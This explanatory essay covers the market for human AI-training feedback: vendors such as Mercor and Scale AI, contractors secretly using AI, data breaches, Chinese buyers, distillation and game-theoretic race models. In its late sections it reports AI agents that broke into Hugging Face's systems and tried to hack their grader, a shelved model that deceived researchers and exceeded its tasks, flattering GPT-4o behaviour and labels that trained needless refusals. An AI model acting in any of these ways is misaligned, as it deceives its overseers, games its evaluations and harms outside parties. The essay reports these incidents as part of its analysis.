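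In 2025, 200 people who rated AI responses for Google lost their jobs, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. They worked for GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi, in a "super rater" programme that required a master's degree or a doctorate. Wired reported that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was using their ratings to train a system to rate responses automatically, with the aim of replacing the raters.

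If Wired read the documents correctly, these specialists were helping to automate their own jobs, but that doesn't establish why they lost those jobs when they did. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* says it is unclear whether the automatic rater was ready to replace them. Many of the workers said they were dismissed because they had complained about pay, and some had tried to form a union earlier that year. GlobalLogic was also still hiring new raters, which it would have had little reason to do if the software could already do their work.

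People who keep general work may earn less from it. A Mercor project involving Meta's short videos ended abruptly in November 2025. Its chat group had at one point held more than 5,000 people. Contractors told Forbes that some of them had earned $21 an hour and were then invited to another project at $16, a cut of 24%. Mercor called the reporting inaccurate, and Foody later said the company had told recruits the project was temporary.

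None of these cases shows a developer laying people off because an AI judge had been shown to work as well as they did. xAI replaced one kind of human work with another, GlobalLogic may have had other motives, and the Mercor project may have finished.

### Contractors who use AI to do the work

Some annotators have secretly automated their own work. Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked through Mercor, for the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Two of the three said people had lost their work for using AI, and one shared what appeared to be their own termination letter. One said, "In a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Mercor says its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

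One internal document mentions more than 10,000 contractors on a single project. Hundreds of people on another project, called Project Lily, read users' real conversations with ChatGPT and rate the responses. Part of their job is to catch responses that are too flattering, a fault that OpenAI's own tests missed in April 2025. OpenAI therefore still pays people for ordinary judgements of its model's answers as well as for difficult expert tasks.

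Catching evaluators who cheat by using AI takes more human work. Other contractors review the submissions, and their instructions forbid them to use AI themselves, including Grammarly and software that claims to detect AI writing. They look for repeated words, certain punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. The instructions also forbid them to explain their suspicions, because that could help evaluators hide their use of AI.

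When annotators secretly use AI, each real human label costs the developer more. If a label costs c and a share u of the labels comes from chatbots, each label from a person costs c / (1 − u). With u at 20%, a developer paying $5 per label spends $6.25 for each human one, not counting reviewers' pay. The larger problem is that the developer can't tell which labels to discard. An AI judge trained on or tested against these labels will look more like a human annotator than it is.

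Nobody outside these companies knows how often contractors use AI to do the work, and the reviewers can't count the people they fail to catch. Feedback can also fail to reflect a person's real judgement when no AI is involved. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

OpenAI would have no reason to enforce the ban if it thought AI labels were as good as human ones. However, reviewers look for signs in style and speed more than for mistakes, which may mean that much of the AI-written work has too few errors to give it away.

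### Whether the demand will last

Foody argues that demand for expertise compounds as models improve, and Mercor bases its forecasts on that assumption. The company told potential investors that its revenue would reach nearly $69 billion in 2030. It expected annualised revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, so revenue would have to more than double every year after that. Mercor has only three years of sales to a handful of customers to extrapolate from.

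Mercor's forecasts also imply that contractors will receive a smaller share of its revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 56% in 2030. Contractors could then receive at most 44% of revenue, compared with about two thirds now. If revenue reached $69 billion, that could still be up to about $30 billion a year, but Mercor evidently expects to sell a good deal besides hours of human work.

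Mercor is already preparing for frontier developers to need fewer experts. In July 2026, it bought Deeptune, a start-up that recreates business software for AI agents to practise on. Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback for certain tasks. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, though the salary figure presumably excludes contractors' pay. The company expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from large businesses that want agents tested on their own work. It could therefore keep growing even if frontier developers' demand for experts fell.

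Programming tasks can themselves be made automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which began with about 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public software projects. A language model wrote the installation instructions, and a program kept a task only if at least one test failed before the proposed change and passed after it. This produced 21,336 tasks without new work from experts. A related method, SWE-smith, has a model add bugs to working programs, so a developer can produce as many broken programs as it wants.

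Yet Kourabi and Patel also found that developers wanted human contractors for coding more than for any other field. Automation had not removed that demand by January 2026, presumably because developers wanted harder or more realistic tasks than the automatic methods could make. They also report that people still wrote most rubrics, but they see great promise in having models write them and expect the quality to improve as models do. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that, for health questions, a model given a good reference answer could write rubrics about as useful as those from clinicians.

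In 2024 OpenAI forecast that its spending on bought data would fall by 60% before the end of the decade, which is the best evidence that a developer expected to need less of it. The forecast gives no reason for the decline, and PC Gamer was guessing when it suggested that OpenAI would train more on AI-generated data. There is little sign of the decline so far. Model developers paid Mercor about $560 million in the first half of 2026, and Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more on data than any rival.

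OpenAI's early forecasts have generally been unreliable. The company later estimated that it had spent about $2 billion more on training in 2025 than it had budgeted, and The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports another large upward revision in 2026. As with training, the forecast for data may have been too low because the company kept finding more things worth paying for.

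The evidence up to 2026 fits growing demand for expertise better than a decline. But the evidence would look much the same if demand were about to peak, because developers would need many experts to write the tasks and rubrics from which models learn to write their own. Most contracts last a few months and some projects end overnight, so a developer could cut this spending within a quarter.

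## How developers compete for annotators and data vendors

Rival developers buy human work from the same few companies. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Dina. When one of them hires a Mercor lawyer for an afternoon, the others can't hire that lawyer at the same time. A shared vendor also learns much about each customer's plans, and the risk of exposing those plans has twice led developers to pull back from a large vendor.

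### Who gets annotators first

Vendors prefer large, well-known buyers, which makes human data harder for newcomers to get. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or a reward model that someone else has trained. These teams are automating partly because annotators are hard to get, regardless of the price per label.

A newcomer with enough money can still get data vendors to work with it. Lambert notes that vendors also favour customers who might spend a lot later, and 茄子 lists two young developers, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, among Mercor's clients. The shortage probably harms small companies and academic groups more than start-ups with rich investors.

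Vendors also compete for people. In February 2026, Mercor tried to recruit employees of a smaller vendor, micro1, with signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million, according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026). Suitable experts have also become harder to find. In *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, Mercor vice-president Chirag Mahapatra says, for example, that an engineer who writes good Python is no longer enough, because the model now needs examples of how that engineer connects a company's customer database to its other tools.

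### What a vendor can learn about its customers

A vendor has to see some of what the developer is working on to do its job. Suppose a developer orders 5,000 spreadsheet audits in March, for delivery by May, and sends responses from an unreleased model for accountants to compare. In the fourth week it asks for more spreadsheets with errors hidden in the formulas. Anyone at the vendor who sees these requests can guess that the developer is preparing something for accountants, roughly when it will be ready, and what the model still gets wrong.

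The instructions a developer gives annotators may be more useful to a competitor than the labels. The instructions set out how the model should behave in difficult cases, and developers often learn what to put in them from mistakes. OpenAI's safety team, for instance, noticed the gap in its instructions about needless refusals only after it had trained a model on the labels. A competitor that read the corrected instructions would learn the same thing without having to train a model first.

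Vendors also learn which data improves models. During a contract, they want to know whether their batches are helping so they can correct later ones, and good customers tell them. A vendor with five large customers may therefore know more about this than some of those customers do.

Preference labels are less useful to a rival because they describe one model's responses. Tasks and rubrics don't have this limitation.

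### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for a new unit working on superintelligence, and Fortune reported that more Scale employees would probably follow him.

Google and OpenAI were also Scale customers. Staying would mean sending their tasks and instructions to a company half owned by a competitor, which now also employed Scale's former chief executive. On 13 June, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. In *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, Buteau attributes the plan to fear of strategic and technical leaks, and writes that "neutrality is now part of the product".

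OpenAI's reasons are less clear. Just after the deal, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, indicated that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, saying "We don't want to ice the ecosystem". Days later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out the work. The spokesperson said Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs, and that OpenAI had decided over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more expertise than Scale could offer. Forbes had also reported that OpenAI had been reducing its work with Scale for months. If the spokesperson's account is right, OpenAI left mainly to get better experts, and the deal at most made it leave sooner.

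TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that many developers stopped working with Scale after the deal and that Mercor clearly benefited. Fortune's source said OpenAI had already been relying more on Mercor.

The customers in these reports moved to other vendors. After the Scale deal, at least some of the developers with the most secrets to protect looked for different people rather than replacing people with AI judges, which suggests that secrecy was not a strong reason to automate. Meta also bought from other vendors, and was still a Mercor customer in 2026, when it owned nearly half of Scale.

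### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026, attackers breached Mercor by putting malicious code into a version of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to language models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). On 30 March, the group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the files allegedly included personal details, video interviews with experts, source code and other company secrets.

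Meta indefinitely paused all its work with Mercor after a data breach, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry* (2026). Meta had not lifted the pause by late July. OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, but OpenAI kept its Mercor projects running. Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach* reports that OpenAI was reviewing its proprietary datasets and said the breach did not affect its users' data.

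The asking price for the stolen data was allegedly $1 million, and the buyer would not get exclusive use of it. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so the price was less than one day's pay for them. If the files held finished training data from many projects, a buyer would have got it for a tiny fraction of its production cost. But Kannegieter points out that outsiders don't know how much of the stolen data was training data rather than information about the contractors.

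Mercor lost a large customer because of the breach but kept growing. Other developers evidently needed its experts more than they feared another leak, or they couldn't find another vendor that was both large enough and safer.

### Chinese developers as customers

American vendors also sell to Chinese developers. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

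The known sales make up a small part of that total. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, which summarised the Forbes report, the vendor AfterQuery has $50 million or more in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, who also accounted for about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue. Mercor's sales reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June, and 2% of that would be $40 million a year. Together, these sales come to about $90 million, so Surge AI, Turing and other vendors would have to account for the remaining $410 million.

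虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) estimates China's core budget for high-end data at one to two billion yuan (roughly $150–300 million). Even if all of that went to American companies, it would be less than Forbes's total of $500 million. The two estimates may cover different kinds of data, but Forbes's figure could easily be too high.

Chinese developers differ in how much data they buy. The table combines reports from EconoTimes, Roko's Basilisk and 虎嗅网 with Wong's notes in *The data industry is still immature*, which describe how Chinese developers see their suppliers.

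| Developer | Reported buying and in-house work |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | bought more from outside in 2026, apparently including software-engineering environments from Mercor; has its own annotation team |
| ByteDance | bought more from outside in 2026; has its own annotation team |
| Tencent | bought more from outside in 2026; asked US vendors for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI |
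| DeepSeek | has staff whose job is to buy data |
| MiniMax | only recently began to set up a purchasing process |
| Moonshot AI | seldom buys from outside, though SemiAnalysis believes it bought environments from Surge AI |

SemiAnalysis also believes that Surge's environments did much to improve Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). SemiAnalysis is an outside firm, and its view is hard to reconcile with the report that Moonshot seldom buys. Mercor has published a test in which it trained a version of Qwen, Alibaba's openly available model, on 1,928 tasks prepared by its specialists. On a separate set of 480 problems, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16% to 27%. Mercor chose the example to sell its services, but the result suggests why a developer that is behind would want such tasks.

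Lambert visited six Chinese AI organisations and Alibaba's Beijing office in May 2026 and found that they tended to build their reinforcement learning data instead of buying it, according to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026), *Lambert: Notes from inside China's AI labs*. Wong says this is because, in their experience, data from vendors is usually worse than what their own researchers can make. At DeepSeek, nine in ten researchers work on data, according to a source of 虎嗅网. Groups waiting for computing chips can spend the time labelling data.

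### China's own vendors

China now has a data industry modelled on the American one and six months to a year behind it. The best-known start-up, UniPat, was less than a year old in September 2026, when reports emerged that it was raising about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Alibaba is reportedly leading the round, with Tencent and the venture firm HongShan (formerly Sequoia China) taking part. UniPat's founder, Li Kuan (李宽), had trained models and prepared training material on Alibaba's Qwen team. If the reports are right, UniPat's rivals will have the same worry about Alibaba and Tencent that Google had about Meta.

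Chinese buyers pay 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $150–440) for one record of how a real user worked through a task, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of complex office work. At 10,000 yuan per record, a set the size of Mercor's 1,928 tasks would cost about $2.8 million.

High prices have attracted fraud. In one case that 虎嗅网 describes, an order worth five million yuan passed through several layers of subcontractors, and the people at the end were paid 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the delivery was careful work and the rest was padding, so a buyer who checked only the start would have missed the problem.

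Large developers have responded with ablation tests, in which they train a model with and without one vendor's data and compare the results. They permanently drop vendors whose data doesn't help. These tests require computing power and staff who can interpret them, so small buyers are more likely to end up with padded data. According to the same article, some vendors pass off AI-generated material as expert work, so their customers unknowingly receive automated feedback instead of human feedback.

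### Objections to selling to both sides

Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants more Chinese developers as customers, Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, citing two people with knowledge of the plan.

Some American politicians, including the Republican congressman Michael McCaul, want the government to refuse contracts to data vendors that help firms with ties to the Chinese military. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, quotes McCaul complaining that American companies "package up our best human expertise" for such firms.

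In December 2026, founders of Mercor's competitors micro1 and Scale AI also criticised it for selling training data to Chinese customers, according to a Forbes article summarised in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова, 2026). Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue, and he denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. His critics would gain if Mercor lost business, and Mercor had targeted micro1 in a recruiting campaign in February. Forbes reported a 2% share for the second quarter, but both figures could be true if Mercor's other sales have since grown faster than its sales to Chinese customers.

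Chinese developers benefit from what data vendors learned while working for American customers, even without access to those customers' own data. Mahapatra told 虎嗅网 that some datasets are exclusive to the developer that helped design them, while Mercor may sell others to several buyers. Forbes reported that ready-made data may also save Chinese developers time they would otherwise spend testing training methods.

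### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can avoid most of this market through distillation, which means training on the output of a rival's model. In the simplest form, the developer sends prompts to the rival's model through its paid interface and trains its own model to imitate the responses. In another form, the developer's own model writes two responses and the rival's model picks the better one. These labels are on-policy, meaning they judge responses the developer's own model wrote, and the developer benefits from whatever the rival spent on teaching its model to recognise a good answer.

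Suppose a developer wants 100,000 worked answers to professional questions (the figures are invented). If experts charge $100 an hour and spend an hour on each answer, the total is $10 million, compared with $10,000 if a rival's model writes them for 10 cents each. The developer still needs the questions and should have someone check a sample of the answers, but it avoids nearly all of the expert cost.

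Copying another model can also work better than feedback, as Sharma and colleagues found with models that imitated GPT-4. But a developer that wants to overtake its rival needs another source of feedback.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using model outputs to build competing models. This ban is hard to enforce because a request to summarise a contract looks the same whether the customer wants the summary or training data. An unusual volume of requests may reveal that a customer is collecting training data, but a determined customer can spread the requests over many accounts.

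By April 2026, Anthropic had publicly accused Moonshot AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek of distilling its Claude models on a mass scale. OpenAI had raised similar concerns, including in a letter to the House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, and the accusations alone don't show how much those developers gained. Some of the developers' progress came from other sources, such as the automatic checks DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

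Copying makes human data a worse investment for the company that pays for it. Let C be the cost of a dataset, v the monthly value of the advantage it gives, and L the number of months before rivals catch up. The net return is

v × L − C

If the data costs $50 million and the advantage is worth $8 million a month, a developer that keeps its lead for a year makes a profit of $46 million. If rivals use the model's answers to copy the improvement within four months, the developer loses $18 million. It breaks even if the lead lasts a little over six months. Kannegieter makes the same argument about theft, asking why anyone would invest in specialised datasets if hackers let others use them free.

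Developers are nevertheless spending more on human work than they used to, so copying has not removed the incentive to pay for it. The formula may understate what the data is worth to them, because a developer that stops buying could fall behind rivals that don't, and avoiding that loss is also a return. Rivals also can't copy everything the developer bought. They can collect a model's answers to legal questions, but not the rubrics used to train it to answer well, which the developer can reuse on its next model.

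### In-house judges and exclusive data

A developer that uses its own model as a judge doesn't have to show unreleased responses to a vendor or book annotators weeks ahead, and no competitor can buy a stake in its supplier. The advantage is greatest for routine comparisons, which would otherwise expose a new model's responses to thousands of contractors.

Developers can also keep the work away from vendors by employing annotators directly, as ByteDance, Alibaba and xAI do. Secrecy is therefore a reason to bring feedback in-house, but only a weak reason to automate it. An AI judge does have one further advantage, since human annotators can move to a competitor and will remember the instructions well.

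Exclusive rights to human data are most worth buying when rivals could also use the data. Suppose a vendor wants to earn $1.5 million from a set of tasks. It can charge one customer the full amount or four customers $375,000 each. Exclusivity then costs the buyer an extra $1,125,000, which is worth paying only if keeping the tasks from the other three customers is worth at least that much. A developer has little reason to pay such a premium for preference labels on its own model's responses, since the labels would be of little use to anyone else.

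A small developer may have no model good enough to judge responses. If it uses a rival's model instead, it sends that rival the same prompts and unreleased responses it would have been nervous about showing to a vendor.

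## How far competition explains the move to automated feedback

A developer might replace annotators with an AI judge because the judge is cheaper, because people can't do the judging, or because it fears falling behind competitors. Frontier developers probably have all three reasons at once, so we can't infer from the switch alone which one mattered. But we would expect different reasons to lead to differences in which judgements the developer automates first, when it does so, and how much checking it does beforehand.

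| Cause | What goes first | When | What would change without rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | large orders of routine comparisons | once an AI judge is cheap enough and good enough | very little |
| Work too hard or too plentiful for people | long programs, research reports, the millions of responses in a reinforcement learning run | once models produce such work | nothing, and free human labels wouldn't help either |
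| Fear of falling behind | whatever holds up the next model | around rivals' releases, sometimes before the judge is ready | developers would wait and check for longer |

The second row covers a lot of what developers now do. Even without competitors, no developer would have had people read the 5.3 million responses that DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated during training. Cost explains much of the rest.

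Neither of these causes explains carelessness, though, since a frontier developer saves very little money by leaving an AI judge unchecked. If competition has a separate effect, developers should be rushing, by relying on judges that nobody has tested properly or by stopping human review while reviewers are still finding mistakes.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a race affects caution. Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

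Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Start with teams that don't know how capable anyone is, themselves included. They all choose the same s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

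s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams are completely safe, while five teams choose s = 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster. The five gain nothing from this, because they all cut precautions by the same amount and the most capable team still finishes first.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The most capable team wins in every version, but the risk differs. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1:

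| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its level of precaution at s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, because at that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own precautions to overtake. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk, and one that is 1 ahead runs none.

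Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Extra teams then make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took chances. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss feedback, but we can read s as the care a developer takes over it. The key quantity is then µ, which measures how much other differences between developers matter relative to the time they could save by taking less care. Checking an AI judge takes about a week, while a full order of human labels can take six weeks or more. If the leading developers are a few months apart, a six-week delay may well change who releases first, but a one-week delay usually won't. So we should expect strong pressure to stop waiting for human labels, and much weaker pressure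 to skip checking the AI judge that replaces them.

Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model assumes a single finish line, whereas developers release new models every couple of months and share the market. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes newer work that drops this assumption. In one model, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. They race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' result that ignorance makes everyone safer. The results probably differ because a team in the 2013 model chooses once and has no agreement to keep, while a firm that has agreed to go slowly needs to see whether its rival is doing the same.

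Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a race changes behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's last move. The players weren't running AI companies, and the unsafe option in the game offered speed and a chance to catch up. If developers behave similarly, those that lag should automate feedback soonest. But laggards also tend to have less money, and vendors serve them last when assigning annotators, so finding that they automate early would be weak evidence that competition was the cause.

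### When competition rewards careful feedback

Competition makes many products safer. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, asked when this should hold for AI. They argued that a profit-seeking company will invest in safety if customers care how safe its product is and can tell, if the company knows how safe it is, and if lost sales, lawsuits or fines make the company pay for the harm it does. In their view, drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety mainly because regulation, liability and the market have made failures expensive.

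They expected these incentives to be weaker in AI, because neither customers nor developers can easily measure how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

For feedback, the first condition holds only in some cases. Users notice quickly when a model refuses harmless requests, and a developer whose labels train it to do so will lose customers to one with better labels. But users may enjoy other faults, as some apparently did when a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter them. And a user who asks a legal question they don't understand can't tell a correct answer from a confidently stated mistake, and an ordinary annotator may not be able to either. Competition therefore protects the quality of feedback best where cheap human feedback would also have worked.

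Developers compete for recruits as well as customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that other companies then become much more interested in those practices, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei runs Anthropic and has an obvious interest in the story, but competition for recruits could work better for feedback than competition for customers does, because engineers, unlike customers, know how a company makes its labels.

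Askell and colleagues also doubt their own starting assumption that being first is an advantage. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think these later entrants often do better than the leader. AI developers can also train on a rival's outputs, which shortens the rival's lead and so gives companies less reason to hurry for one.

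### Two developers and one decision

In this example, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep slower human review or automate it. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first in each pair.

| | B keeps human review | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human review** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **A automates** | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps its reviewers, A gets 12 if it automates and 10 if it doesn't. If B automates, A gets 8 if it automates and 6 if it doesn't. A therefore automates regardless of what it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 8 instead of the 10 it would get if both kept their reviewers.

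Askell and colleagues give a general condition for restraint. If A thinks B will keep human review with probability p, A should keep it too when

p × 10 + (1 − p) × 6 > p × 12 + (1 − p) × 8

The left side is 6 + 4p and the right side is 8 + 4p, so the condition never holds. Trust alone doesn't help here, because even a developer that is certain its rival will hold back does better by automating.

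The developers will keep human review only if something changes the payoffs. Suppose customers or regulators penalize a developer that automates alone, reducing its payoff by 3 points, from 12 to 9. A should then keep human review only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If both developers face the 3-point penalty whenever they automate, each keeps human review whatever the other does.

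Repetition also makes restraint easier to sustain. Suppose the developers face the same choice at every release, and each will automate for good once it sees the other do so. Restraint is the better choice if a developer values the next release at least half as much as the current one and would spot the other's switch immediately. But nobody outside a company sees who labelled its training data, and if the discovery takes four releases, the developer must value each release at least 84% as much as the one before it.

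All of this depends on the 8, which assumes that AI judges are worse than people in some way that costs both developers. If the judging is good enough that joint automation pays 11 each, both still automate, and both are better off than before. There is no conflict left to solve. (The public might still lose, if the harm falls on people outside the two companies.)

The argument about competition depends partly on how accurate AI judges are, and the answer may differ from task to task, even for a single developer. 11 seems closer to the truth for short summaries, where AI labels worked about as well as human ones, while 8 seems closer for choosing between research proposals, where AI judges did little better than guessing.

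An outsider who sees only that both companies automated can't tell the two cases apart. Whether the companies would support a rule requiring both to keep human review would be more informative. If each gets 8 when both automate, both would gain 2 from the rule, but if each gets 11, both would lose 1 and should oppose it.

### What developers have said and done

Developers have asked for rules of roughly this kind, though not about labels. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic,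 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the companies' position to the game described above.

This is good evidence that people at these companies feel they can't slow down alone. But they were talking about the overall pace of development, especially AI that builds better AI. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. His November essay proposes legislation on five subjects: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and the general pace of progress. Keeping human annotators isn't one of them. Perhaps developers think automated feedback is good enough, or consider keeping annotators a small matter compared with the other subjects.

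In April 2025 the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months, and linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, so the amount of testing may not have fallen as much as the time. The same month, OpenAI's revised safety framework said the company might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

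In September 2026, however, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

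A company that always put competition first would have released the model. But OpenAI was not giving up its place in the market by holding it back. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two smaller models the week before, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The decision probably left OpenAI with a weaker flagship for a month or so. Releasing a model that deceives people might have hurt it more, even commercially.

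Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's files against theft and to improve its alignment work. Amodei, the chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The labelling contract that Lambert describes also lasted six weeks. Amodei therefore saw a delay of that length as a real sacrifice, but his company still accepted it.

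OpenAI had also paused some training in the summer, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Amodei, the agents also tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. A bad automatic check can lead to incidents like this, and this one alarmed the whole industry. In Askell and colleagues' terms, such incidents raise the "shared downside" of carelessness, which should make cooperation easier.

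Nearly all of this evidence is about testing and release, and it doesn't transfer easily to training labels, because a company could rush its tests without rushing its labeling. Testing comes last, so each extra day of tests on a finished model delays the release by a day, and a rival's announcement makes that delay more damaging. Developers collect labels earlier and alongside other work, so a slow batch may not delay anything.

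Conversely, OpenAI might automate nearly all its feedback and rely on alignment tests to catch a bad result. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the tests could stop a release, but it doesn't show whether people or AI judges had supplied the feedback, or whether different feedback would have prevented the faults.

In 2026 OpenAI was still paying people to rate ChatGPT's responses. It is plausible that a company willing to shorten tests would be even more willing to cut labelling, because outside testers can tell journalists about shortened tests while hardly anyone outside the company can see the labelling, but this is a guess about the company's character.

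The clearest evidence that competition is not the main cause comes from groups with no product to sell. University researchers and small open-model teams adopted AI labels early and eagerly. Bansal and colleagues cut the price of 50,000 comparisons from about $18,000 to $100 by using an AI judge. Many newcomers also struggle to find annotators. Academics do compete to publish, but a shortage of money and annotators explains their choice well enough.

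These groups show that low cost is enough to cause automation, but not that it is the only cause at a company that can afford $18,000, or $18 million. For frontier developers, cost and volume still seem sufficient to explain most of the switch, and competition is a plausible reason for its speed. No public evidence shows a developer adopting an AI judge before it was ready because a rival was close.

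### Could developers agree to keep human review?

If developers really are stuck at 8 each, they should want a binding agreement, but American antitrust law makes one risky. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his first essay calling for slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, publicly agreed with him the same day. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic and the other three companies on behalf of all such subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say these statements amounted to an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable.

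Huamani reports that they object to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. In the two-developer game, their position would allow either developer to choose restraint and get 6, but forbid the agreement that gets both of them 10.

Amodei had anticipated the problem, and in his essay he asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting the work.

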